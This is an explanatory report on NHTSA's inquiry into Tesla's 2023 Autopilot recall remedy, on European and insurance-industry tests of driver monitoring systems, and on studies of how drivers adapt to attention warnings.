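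NHTSA also noted that Tesla had altered the sensitivity and time window of the checks that follow activation, so the remedy was already changing. Tesla had released other updates to reduce hydroplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in turn lanes, and NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall. These updates also complicate any later comparison. If low-traction crashes fell in 2024, an evaluator who looked only at crash totals might credit the driver warnings with an improvement that came from the hydroplaning update.

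### The questions NHTSA asked

On May 6, 2024, NHTSA sent Tesla 17 questions, due by July 1. Failing to answer fully could cost the company up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $136 million for a related series of violations. Together, the questions amount to a plan for testing whether a fix has changed how drivers behave. They cover Tesla's evidence from before the release, the behavior of the whole fleet afterwards, and the details of individual crashes.

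For each of the five parts, NHTSA asked how Tesla had validated the design using human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, and whether it had tested the part on human participants. It asked for the dates, aims and findings of every test, including planned ones. Participant tests could provide evidence that a track test cannot. Tesla could, for example, have given one group of drivers the old alerts and another the new ones, and compared how long each took to look back at the road. NHTSA also asked how many employees worked on human factors, what experience their jobs required, and whether any of those jobs no longer existed.

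NHTSA then asked whether Tesla had predicted what percentage of the relevant crashes each part would prevent, and how it had calculated the number. A prediction makes a fix much easier to judge, because without one almost any drop in crashes could pass for success. If Tesla had expected the single-pull setting to prevent half of the override crashes, for example, later data could contradict that. But NHTSA asked five months after the recall, when most of the cars already had the update. For a fair test, a regulator would ask for the prediction before any cars received the update.

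NHTSA also required Tesla to report how far its cars had driven each month, with and without Autopilot in use, from January 2021 to the recall. From December 12, 2023, it required weekly figures in three categories: Autopilot in use with the remedy, Autopilot in use without the remedy, and Autopilot not in use. Dividing crash counts by these mileages gives crash rates. If cars with the remedy had 20 crashes in 400 million Autopilot miles and cars without it had 5 in 50 million, the cars with the remedy would have four times as many crashes but half the crash rate.

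NHTSA had reason to be careful about mileage. It had once reported that crash rates fell by 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim* (2019), by the research company Quality Control Systems Corp., concluded that the drop was an artifact of how the agency had treated missing mileage. It found that the crash rate rose in the cars with apparently exact mileage both before and after installation. Autosteer was a different update, but the same error could make a recall remedy look effective when it isn't.

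Even accurate mileage would leave some problems. According to NHTSA, only about 209,000 cars still lacked the remedy at the end of March 2024, and about 24,000 at the end of 2025. The most useful comparison, between cars with and without the remedy in the same week, was therefore available for only a few months. Cars that went longer without the update may also have been older or driven less. In its letter, NHTSA asked for the type of road in each crash but not for mileage by type of road. Without that mileage, a drop in the crash rate caused by a shift of Autopilot driving from city streets to highways could be mistaken for an improvement in attention.

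NHTSA also asked for weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings, strikes, strikeouts and suspensions. Warning counts are ambiguous on their own. Stricter software would produce more warnings even if drivers behaved as before, so a rise after the update could mean that the new checks were working. A later fall could mean that drivers had learned to pay attention, but it could equally mean that they had learned to nudge the wheel in time or were using Autopilot less. An evaluator would have to divide the warnings by Autopilot mileage to rule out reduced use.

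The dates of strikes and suspensions in each car are more informative, because NHTSA could use them to check whether drivers collected fewer strikes per mile in the months after a suspension than before it. Some of any drop would probably have happened without the suspension, because drivers usually reach the limit after collecting strikes faster than is normal for them. It would be better to compare drivers who barely reached the limit with drivers who fell just short of it. Several people may also share a car, so a month without strikes after a suspension might reflect a different person's driving.

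For each crash, NHTSA asked whether the car had the remedy installed, how many alerts the driver had received on that trip, what type the last alert was, and how long before the collision it came. Comparing the timing of the last alert with how long the hazard was visible helps show what needs to improve. If a stopped truck was visible for 8 seconds and the last alert came 2 minutes before impact, the software probably treated an inattentive driver as attentive, which calls for better detection. If the alert came 6 seconds before impact and the driver did nothing, the software detected a problem but the warning failed, so a more effective warning is needed.

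In its letter, NHTSA counts any crash in which Autopilot was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the collision. This window is especially important for override crashes, because Autosteer is already off when the car leaves its lane. The definition excludes Full Self-Driving, but NHTSA asked which cars had ever had that system, including through free trials. The Autopilot data would no longer include the miles, and possibly the habits, of owners who switched to Full Self-Driving.

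NHTSA's detailed request did not ask how often ordinary drivers look away from the road on trips that end safely. Warnings and strikes mostly record behavior that the remedy itself enforces, so using them to evaluate the remedy would be circular, as described earlier. NHTSA did ask about the role of the cabin camera and what data investigators could recover from it. Apart from the camera data, the most likely source of an independent measure was any testing Tesla had done with human participants.

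### Tesla's replies and outside criticism

Tesla sent its first reply on the day of the deadline. The public cannot read any of it because Tesla requested confidential treatment for the entire response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). US law allows companies to request confidentiality for business information, and some of the material, such as engineering documents, may well deserve it. The case seems weaker for keeping secret whether a company tested its warnings on drivers at all.

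Tesla had longer to answer the questions about how it had designed and validated the remedy. In August 2024, NHTSA moved the deadline for most of them to August 28 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, 2024). A second NHTSA memo extended the deadline for the attachments about updates outside the recall to September 4. Both memos give technical reasons connected with the agency's new system for uploading documents, so the delays are not a sign that Tesla lacked answers. The memos don't include the answers, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether Tesla had predicted the effect of any part of the remedy.

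Tesla's public position has therefore changed little since its recall filing, in which it said that drivers are responsible for the car, that some misuse Autosteer, and that the added controls encourage them not to. NHTSA has described its own analysis as in line with Tesla's conclusion that the original controls could be insufficient. Tesla did describe the defect that way, but it expressly declined to accept NHTSA's analysis. It could consistently argue that it delivered everything it promised, even if NHTSA found that drivers were no more attentive than before.

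Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, warned in Fortune (2024) that unless NHTSA responded forcefully, "other car companies will start pushing out inadequate remedies". His argument is about incentives. If a company can close an investigation with a remedy that nobody has shown to work, its competitors have little reason to pay for tests with drivers, even if the remedy turns out to prevent crashes. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, was more positive about the agency. She told Fortune that it was responding to criticism from legislators and that its leaders now seemed convinced there was a problem.

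In 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the US Congress, urged the transportation secretary to act after NBC News found dozens of videos of drivers who appeared to be asleep in moving Teslas. He wrote that some owners defeat the monitoring by covering the cabin camera with a folded banknote or by wearing sunglasses, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, a Vietnamese account of the letter. The videos don't show how common such behavior is, and several of his examples involve Full Self-Driving, which lies outside RQ24009. But two years earlier, NHTSA's test center had tested a condition similar to a covered camera and found no change in the first warning.

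### No published result

As of late 2026, NHTSA has published no result from RQ24009, such as a closing summary, a finding on whether the remedy is adequate, or a second recall to replace it. The query still seems to be open more than two years after it began.

NHTSA has made decisions in several other Tesla inquiries in the meantime, but none of them settles whether the Autopilot remedy worked. Besides the Smart Summon and power-steering cases, it closed a preliminary evaluation of unexpected braking in about 695,000 cars in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the agency upgraded its investigation of Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and expanded it to about 3.2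 million vehicles.

The long wait does not by itself suggest that NHTSA has dropped the matter. The agency opened another recall query in February 2024, about a loss of power assistance for brakes and steering after an earlier repair, and did not close it until May 2026.

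## Standard tests of driver monitoring systems

NHTSA did not publish enough detail about its preliminary test of the Autopilot remedy for anyone to repeat it. A standard test specifies the details in advance, so that another laboratory can run it or the same one can repeat it after a software update. NHTSA was still researching driver monitoring in July 2025, and the main standard tests come from Europe and American insurers.

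### How a laboratory scripts inattention

The most detailed test, Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), awards up to 25 points for driver monitoring. Distraction and phone use account for 15 points, and the other 10 are for detecting drivers who are drowsy, asleep, otherwise impaired or unresponsive. The points count towards a safety rating, so a carmaker can legally sell a car that earns none.

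At least two months before testing begins, the manufacturer sends Euro NCAP a dossier that describes how the system works and which kinds of inattention it detects. A laboratory then tests some of those claims in the car. Euro NCAP picks the tests at random. They cover at least half of the gaze locations claimed for each type of movement, apart from looks that driving requires, such as glances at the mirrors.

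The test driver looks away in one of three ways. In an "owl" movement, the head turns towards the target and the eyes follow. In a "lizard" movement, the eyes move while the face stays pointed at the road, so a camera that tracks only the head would miss it. In a body lean, the driver reaches down towards the passenger footwell or twists to look at the back seat.

Each run in Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) begins with the driver travelling in a straight line at 20 to 80 km/h (about 12 to 50 mph) and watching the road for 4 seconds. The driver then looks at the target, taking no more than 0.48 seconds for an owl movement or 0.16 seconds for a lizard movement, and holds the look for up to 5 seconds. When the warning comes, the driver looks back at the road. Video at 25 frames per second or more shows when the eyes left the road, and the laboratory compares the delay before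 the warning with the time the manufacturer declared. The procedure allows a deviation of 0.2 seconds for a single long look.

The system has to work for drivers aged 16 to 80, from small women to tall men, with any skin tone and with eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm. The laboratory only needs a test driver within that range and relies on the manufacturer's dossier for evidence about everyone else. For each test, the driver wears a randomly chosen cap, brimless hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. The monitoring must still work with the mask. It may fail with dark glasses or a hat, provided that the car alerts the driver within 10 seconds.

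### Long looks, short looks and phones

Euro NCAP defines a long distraction as a single uninterrupted look away from the road, with a limit of 3 to 4 seconds that the manufacturer chooses. To pass for owl movements (looks made mainly by turning the head) that are unrelated to driving, for example, the system must detect looks toward both side windows, the passenger's footwell and face, and the central screen.

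For repeated short looks, the standard definition is the cumulative rule described earlier, which is 10 seconds of looking away from the road within a 30-second period. But the July 2026 documents do not specify the 2-second look at the road that was supposed to reset the count. Instead, the manufacturer declares its own reset time, and the test driver keeps every glance at the road shorter than that. A system with a short reset time could have much the same gap as Ford's timer and still match the manufacturer's dossier. Euro NCAP has grounds to object to such a system, because its definition requires a look long enough for the driver to fully interpret the road. It also accepts other ways of detecting short looks and allows the warning to come up to 2 seconds early or late.

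Phone use is a separate category with two levels. The basic level covers positions such as on the driver's knee or lap, or on a dashboard mount. The advanced level includes a phone held high on the steering wheel, in front of the instruments or in view of the windshield. This level comes close to testing for the weakness that investigators found after the Philadelphia crash, but the windshield position excludes the central part of the driver's view. A system could therefore earn full phone points without detecting a phone held directly in the driver's line of sight to the road.

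Warnings earn only half of the points for distractions outside the driving task. The other half goes to cars that respond to a distracted driver by making their safety systems more sensitive. For instance, the forward collision warning or automatic braking must act at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is looking away. At 80 km/h, a car covers about 4.4 meters in that time. The earlier response may prevent some crashes, but it does not change the driver's behavior.

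The protocol lets such a car stop giving distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged the first one. This accommodates drivers who find the warnings annoying and might otherwise switch the whole system off, but it also lets a car score well even if it rarely warns a distracted driver.

### Sleepy drivers and the manufacturer's dossier

Test drivers cannot become drowsy on cue, so laboratories test whether the system detects sleep by having drivers keep their eyes closed until a warning comes. Euro NCAP counts an eye closure of 1 to 2 seconds as a microsleep and one of 3 seconds or more as sleep. It treats a driver as unresponsive after 6 seconds, or if they do not look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning.

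Euro NCAP assesses drowsiness detection mainly from the dossier, though it may also investigate the system. The system must recognize that a driver is drowsy by the time they pass level 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point self-rating on which levels above 7 mean that staying awake takes effort. The system may need up to 10 minutes at 50 km/h or more to learn how a driver behaves, so it could miss someone who sets off tired on a short trip.

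Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests detection rates and limits on false alerts, though Euro NCAP stresses that none of these figures is a pass mark. The suggested detection rate is 80% for most long looks, with no more than one false alert in 20 hours of driving. It is 60% for repeated short looks and phone use, and 40% for drowsiness, microsleep and sleep. For sleep, the guidance allows only about one false alert in 200 hours, and avoiding false alerts usually means missing more real cases.

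A system's average detection rate can hide a complete failure to detect movements towards one place. If a system detects every owl movement towards four of the five places listed above and none towards the fifth, with equal numbers of trials, its detection rate is exactly 80%. The protocol requires the system to cover all five places, but the laboratory may check only three. If the laboratory picks them at random, there is a 40% chance that it won't test the place where the system fails.

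The suggested sample is also small, at about 10 people and 10 trials for each gaze location. If a system detected 8 looks out of 10 at one location, its true detection rate there could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. Pooling trials from all locations narrows that range, but the average can hide a location where the system performs poorly.

### The legal minimum in the European Union

European law is less demanding than Euro NCAP, but carmakers must comply with it. Its distraction-warning requirement applied to new vehicle types from July 7, 2024, and to all new cars, vans, trucks and buses from July 7, 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law. The technical rules appear in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023).

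At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down into the cabin for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. A car at 49 km/h can therefore travel about 82 meters before the warning, compared with 49 meters for a car at 50 km/h. Both limits can increase by 1.5 seconds when a factor the manufacturer has declared, such as a feature of the driver or the surroundings, makes detection harder.

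The rule covers only part of the cabin. The monitored zone lies below a plane that slopes 30 degrees down from the driver's eyes. It excludes the windows, a 10-degree border around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. A driver who turns to a child in the back seat, or reads a phone held just under the windshield, may get no warning from a car that complies with the rule. Manufacturers may choose to extend the zone.

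Testing also covers only single, uninterrupted looks. A manufacturer must ignore very brief glances out of the zone, but it chooses the cutoff and can set it as low as 0.05 seconds. None of the San Antonio driver's glances at the console lasted longer than 1.6 seconds in the recorded period, so they would not have triggered this warning.

The laboratory needs at least one test driver, who can have glasses, headgear or a beard only if the manufacturer agrees. The driver looks at points proposed by the manufacturer in up to 14 kinds of place, including each knee, the glove box, the gear shifter and the infotainment display. The driver looks at each point at least once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, after the system has judged them attentive for at least 15 seconds. The laboratory records a miss if the system gives no warning within 6.5 seconds at the lower speeds or 4 seconds at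 the higher ones. Both limits include an extra half second for measurement error.

A miss leads to up to two retests, in which the driver performs a different distracting action. The car fails only if it misses both retests too, making three misses in a row at the same point. A system that misses one look in five at random has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of missing three in a row. Over 28 measurements (14 places at two speeds), its chance of passing is about 80% (0.992²⁸).

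Real misses probably follow a pattern. A camera that cannot see the driver's eyes at a certain angle will tend to fail at that angle every time, so three tries will expose the problem. The procedure is therefore better at finding a consistent blind spot than a generally unreliable system. Euro NCAP is stricter when it tests whether a car's braking or steering aids respond to distraction. In those tests, the manufacturer has to justify a repeat, and the car must then pass two further runs.

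The manufacturer must also submit evidence from repeated tests with human drivers, showing that the system works for a representative part of the EU's driving population. The rules set no minimum number of drivers. They also require designers to minimize false alarms, but the spot check sets no limit on false alarms.

The European Transport Safety Council criticized the draft rules as weak in a letter to the Commission (ETSC, 2023). The UN's vehicle-standards forum still based its Regulation 183, adopted in March 2026, on the EU rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

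### When the car is steering

The EU's distraction warning may switch off when a Level 2 system is active and has "an appropriate driver monitoring system" of its own. The annexes do not define "appropriate". Switching the warning off avoids duplicate warnings for the same glance, but it also means the legal test described above need not apply to the mode in which a driver's attention is most likely to drift.

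Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) fills part of the gap with a separate grade for cars that steer and control their speed at the same time. The table compares it with the other two European tests.

| | EU distraction warning | Euro NCAP, driver steering | Euro NCAP, car steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Compulsory for new vehicles | Points in the safety rating | Separate grade; a score below 50% for monitoring forfeits the monitoring points in the safety rating |
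| Lowest speed for distraction warnings | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | Depends on the assistance system |
| One long look | 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more; 6 s from 20 km/h | 3 to 4 s | Up to 1.5 times the car's usual limit, such as 4.5 s instead of 3 s |
| Repeated short looks | No requirement | 10 s within 30 s, or another method | Same detection |
| Phone use | Only as a long look down | Basic and advanced positions | Same positions |
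| Drowsiness and sleep | Not covered | Drowsiness, microsleep and sleep | Microsleep and sleep |
| Test driver | At least one, usually without glasses, headgear or beard | Within the required range, with one random accessory | Spot check of the manufacturer's claims |
| Main exemption | Driver can switch it off until the next start; may give way to Level 2 monitoring | Warnings may stop for the trip after one acknowledgment if the car also intervenes | Longer limits in less demanding conditions |
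| Result | Any confirmed miss fails the car | Points for each type of inattention | Points, with a bonus for a lockout |

Euro NCAP gives no points for detecting hands on the wheel by torque alone. To earn points for detecting distraction, a system must also switch off assisted driving within 10 seconds if the monitoring stops working, for example because the camera is completely blocked. NHTSA's testers found no change in Tesla's first warning under similar conditions. Systems earn a bonus if they lock the driver out for the rest of the journey after about three distractions within at most 30 minutes.

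The grade also limits how far good automation can make up for weak monitoring. Euro NCAP scores assistance and driver engagement out of 100 each and uses the lower score, so a car with 90 for assistance and 50 for engagement gets 50. NHTSA criticized a similar imbalance in Autopilot. But the engagement score also covers the system's name, handbook and status display, so a high score does not necessarily mean the car is good at noticing a distracted driver.

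The longer limit in assisted mode is harder to defend because it gives drivers more time to look away when the car has taken over the work that kept them involved. The protocol does require the normal limit in at least one kind of demanding situation. A driver on an empty highway can arguably look away safely for longer, but the stopped Honda in San Antonio was on that kind of road.

Approval authorities apply UN Regulation 171 to driver control assistance systems, roughly what SAE calls Level 2. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, prompt an inattentive driver to re-engage, and make the prompt more urgent if the driver does not respond. A test driver can check these steps in much the same way as a distraction warning, by letting go of the wheel or looking down and timing the car's response.

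The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised), formerly Full Self-Driving, in April 2026. Regulators can't establish before sale how closely European owners will watch the road after months of uneventful trips, which is probably the harder thing to get right.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates the safeguards of Level 2 systems as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A good rating requires the car to monitor both gaze and hand position and to give visual and audible alerts, according to IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*. CollisionWeek (2024) reported that in the first results, from March 2024, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

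Even the system rated "acceptable" scored only "marginal" for driver monitoring, although it scored "good" for attention reminders, according to Insurify's *Most Vehicle Automation Isn’t Making Drivers Safer, Report Says*. The two scores measure different things, so a car can have a loud, well-timed sequence of warnings and still fail to detect when to start it.

Both Tesla systems in that round were rated poor, but they ran software from before the December 2023 recall, according to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. The ratings therefore provide no evidence about the remedy. Repeating the test on updated cars would show whether the monitoring and reminders had improved. IIHS president David Harkey noted that some fixes might need "nothing more than a simple software update". Such an update could raise a system's rating immediately,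 whether or not owners watched the road more.

### Detection is not attention

Euro NCAP instructs the test driver to look back at the road as soon as the warning sounds, so the test cannot be used to find out whether owners ignore it. The EU test likewise ends each measurement when the warning sounds, or 3 seconds after it was due.

The dossier also does not show how often the software detects distraction in ordinary driving. Manufacturers measure detection on short recordings of scripted behavior. They measure false alerts on 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving, in which someone reviews every alert to see whether it was justified, but nobody has to search those hours for distractions that the system missed. Checking a random sample of the same recordings for missed distractions would partly fill this gap.

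Carmakers can also design for a test if they know what it will contain. A Euro NCAP representative told Auto Express that the organization would vary its driver-assistance scenarios from 2026 because everyone already knows the formula for five stars. Random spot checks help, although the list of gaze locations is public. Euro NCAP also takes each car on public roads, where the test driver notes unjustified warnings, and it may withhold points if drivers are likely to find a feature unacceptable. This checks for annoyance rather than attention, but annoyance matters because drivers switch off systems that irritate them.

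The best argument for these tests is that a warning cannot change a driver's behavior if the software never issues it. If a car fails to detect that a test driver has been staring at their lap for 5 seconds, a regulator can reject the system without recruiting ordinary drivers. The tests also isolate the software's effect. Two groups of owners will differ in age, habits and the roads they drive, but a test driver can repeat the same look under the old and new versions, so any consistent difference in the warning must come from the car.

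Failing a standard test is therefore more informative than passing one. For the Autopilot recall, a published test of this kind, with the camera clear and then covered, could have shown whether the update made the warnings earlier or stricter. If the warnings were neither, there would have been little reason to expect drivers to change. Even if the warnings had improved, NHTSA would still have needed evidence from people who didn't know the test script to find out whether drivers changed. Euro NCAP does require manufacturers that claim extra strategies for keeping drivers engaged in assisted mode to include evidence that those strategies are effective, but the protocol does not specify what kind of evidence is good enough.

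## Experiments on how drivers respond to monitoring and warnings

Drivers can respond to warnings in three ways. They may look back at the road when a warning comes. They may also look away less between warnings, which is the aim of an attention fix. Or they may learn when warnings come and do just enough to keep them from escalating. Researchers cannot tell from a car's alert log whether drivers are paying more attention or just timing their responses better, so they have to film them over weeks of driving.

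### A month with Autopilot

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, gave 14 people a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to use as their own car for a month. Twelve were men, and none had used partial automation before. The researchers filmed each driver's face and hands and compared the later weeks with the first. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts. The cars ran pre-recall software, which monitored drivers through the steering wheel, mainly by measuring the force on it, and did not use the cabin camera for this.

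Each alert began silently, with a small icon, a line of text and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, the car usually added a tone and then more tones. Finally, it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the trip.

Between the first week and the fourth, alerts that stopped at the first stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 Autopilot miles (26%), while alerts that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5 (64%). Drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking off the road at something other than the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities such as using a phone or eating.

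One would expect this from drivers who had learned the timing, but a regulator who saw only the escalations would probably have considered the month a success. The size of the fall in escalations is also uncertain, because it is based on only 38 cases in the first week and 9 in the fourth. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 23% to 83%.

The alerts did little to bring drivers' eyes back to the road. Drivers looked at the road, windows or mirrors for 77% of the 10 seconds before a first-stage alert, 56% of the time during the alert and 74% of the 10 seconds afterwards. Most of the drop came from drivers looking at the central screen, where the warning appeared. A car can therefore log a prompt response while the driver is watching the road less than before the alert.

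Mueller and colleagues write in their abstract that people learned to respond faster, and first-stage alerts did become about 0.4 seconds shorter. But in both the first week and the fourth, drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back. The alerts may have become shorter because drivers who already had a hand on the wheel learned to nudge it immediately.

The study cannot show whether drivers looked away less between alerts, because the researchers coded gaze only from 10 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it. Alerts lasted 3 seconds on average, so the coded periods total at most 25 hours, while driving 12,161 miles at 60 mph would take about 200 hours. The researchers also could not code gaze for about a third of the first-stage alerts, for instance because it was dark or the driver wore sunglasses.

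The motoring organization AAA also found that attention warnings increased over six to eight weeks of use, according to AutoVision News' *AAA Research Shows Drivers Become Comfortable With ADAS Over Time*. Like Tesla's count, AAA's doesn't show what drivers did when no warning was sounding.

### Volvo drivers before and after an update

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, studied a software change they had not planned. They lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each, to compare manual driving with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. During the study, a Volvo dealership installed two updates as part of routine maintenance. The first, in June 2017, kept the automated steering on in more places. The second, in July 2018, made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent, with an icon that turned from amber to red and tones that began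 to pulse.

The researchers split the drivers into three groups by the software in their cars. They then coded video of highway driving for tasks that occupy a driver's eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, eating or grooming. The table shows the share of driving time spent on these tasks.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Total hours with Pilot Assist |
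|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 2.6 |
| After the steering update (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 3.0 |
| After the warning update (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 25.9 |

The group with the stronger warnings was the most distracted, but the warnings may not be the cause. By then the researchers were recruiting people who drove at least 100 highway miles a week, and the training they gave participants put more emphasis on the benefits of automation. This group was also more distracted when driving manually. The figures for the earlier groups are based on very little driving. The 24.7% in the middle row comes from ten people who used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total.

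Reagan said the researchers "couldn't say for sure" that the differences between the groups "were related to the software changes", according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), the journal version of the study by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, gives heavy highway use as a possible reason the last group was distracted from the start.

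The new warnings may still have led drivers to return their hands to the wheel sooner. With Pilot Assist on, drivers in the last group took both hands off the wheel for about 4 seconds at a time, compared with 11 seconds for the first group in its final two weeks. Volvo representatives told the researchers that shorter episodes were consistent with the design. But the middle group, which still had the old warnings, almost never took both hands off. With so few drivers, differences between people can easily look like an effect of the software.

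The obvious improvement would be to study the same drivers before and after a software update. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this. Such a study is feasible, since Reagan and colleagues describe work by McDonnell and others in which people drove the same test routes before and after six weeks with a car. In that work, the drivers' experience changed rather than the software.

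### Earlier studies of Tesla drivers

Older research mostly tested whether drivers behave differently with automation on. Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, had ten people commute on a busy interstate in a Tesla Model S for a week, using Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable. Reagan and colleagues list this study among the field studies that found drivers looked down or inside the car more and had looser control of the wheel. The study compared driving with and without Autopilot but did not track how behavior changed over the week.

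Morando and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, studied 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after the owners turned Autopilot on, the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%, and they glanced down and at the central screen more often. Because the change was sudden, it looks more like a choice to do something else while the car steered than like the gradual decline that Mackworth measured. A warning might influence a choice more easily than it could prevent a lapse, but the study did not test that.

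In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, the same group (Morando and colleagues, 2021) also used 290 uneventful cases to build a statistical model of where drivers look around the moment they turn Autopilot off. They intended it as a quantitative reference for how automation changes where drivers look. An evaluator could use it as one baseline for updated cars, although it covers only a small and perhaps atypical part of each trip.

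### False alarms and lockouts

Mueller and colleagues found that in 52% of Autopilot's first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to register. These alerts were false alarms in the sense that the driver was already meeting Tesla's hands-on-wheel requirement, though some of these drivers may still have been inattentive.

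False alarms also change how to read the 26% rise in alerts. The share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the fourth. If those shares hold for all alerts, alerts with both hands off more than tripled, from roughly 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles, while alerts with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not code every alert, but it suggests that drivers who held the wheel learned to satisfy the sensor, while hands-free driving became much more common.

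Drivers who get frequent false alarms might also learn to dismiss warnings without looking up. None of these studies varied the number of false alarms to test this.

The evidence on lockouts comes from only four of the 14 Tesla drivers, one of whom had 12 of the 16 lockouts. The weekly count fell from nine to four, then two, then one. Mueller and colleagues concluded that slowing the car and locking the driver out deters serious misuse, especially among people prone to it. Deterrence is plausible because regular users in an earlier survey by some of the same researchers strongly disliked measures such as lockouts, but found ordinary reminders only mildly annoying.

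Lockouts became rarer over the weeks of the study, but no group drove without the lockout for comparison, and escalated alerts of all kinds also became rarer. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the alerts began. Some of these new users may not have understood that they had to turn the wheel slightly as well as hold it. If so, lockouts became rarer partly because drivers learned how the sensor worked.

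Three of the four drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them after 2 seconds. They may have missed the message or not understood it. A lockout still disables Autopilot when the driver doesn't understand it, but it is less likely to change how the driver behaves on the next trip. These lockouts ended with the trip, so the study provides no direct evidence about the one-week suspension in the recall remedy.

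### Eyes on the road and readiness to act

*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measured where drivers looked and how they responded to a hazard. In two studies, 45 people each made five 25-minute city drives, a day or two apart, in a simulator with a hands-free Level 2 system. They had a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach. The monitoring software combined a 5-second timer like Ford's with Euro NCAP's cumulative rule.

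In the first study, the automation handled every situation for 22 drivers. In the second, it prompted 23 other drivers to take over five times per drive, with 4 seconds' notice. Near the end of the last drive in both studies, the system failed without warning, and the car did not slow for a 10 km/h sign or for a construction barrier about 50 meters beyond it. A driver traveling at the 30 km/h limit had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

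| Response to the failure | No takeover requests (22 drivers) | Regular takeover requests (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had received takeover requests and drivers who hadn't both spent about 20% of their time looking away from the road, with no significant difference between the groups. Yet those who had received requests reacted significantly faster. The share of time drivers spend looking at the road therefore doesn't capture everything that affects how they react in an emergency. The faster group trusted the system less and checked the instruments more, but it had also practiced taking over, so the experiment can't show which of these differences made it faster.

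The two studies took place months apart, so drivers were not randomly assigned between them, and most participants were young men. All participants had gaze monitoring, so the results do not show how many collisions the monitoring prevented. The researchers analyzed gaze only up to the failure, so the results also do not show whether the three drivers who hit the barrier were then looking at it or at the tablet.

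Researchers can measure how drivers respond to hazards on real roads without staging the hazards. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems. They calculated the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next 5 seconds than at any point in the previous 5. When drivers braked, the time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual control, on average.

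A regulator who timed only how fast drivers take over would miss that interval. But the recordings contain no gaze data, so they cannot show whether a driver braked late because they looked away or because they misjudged the gap. Many recordings also came from users of openpilot, an add-on driver-assistance system, who are probably more interested in automation than most owners.

### How an average can hide the longest looks

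In the first simulator study, drivers consistently looked away about 20% of the time, but individual glances away tended to be longer by the third and fourth drives. Nkusi and colleagues did not test that trend statistically, and it partly reversed in the fifth drive. Still, it illustrates why an evaluator should look at the whole distribution of glances. An average can improve while the most dangerous glances stay the same, as in this invented example of one driver over ten minutes.

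| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 80 short looks away | 1.5 s each | 0.9 s each |
| 4 long looks away | 4.5 s each | 4.5 s each |
| Total time looking away | 138 s | 90 s |
| Share of the ten minutes | 23% | 15% |
| Average look away | 1.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Longest look away | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |

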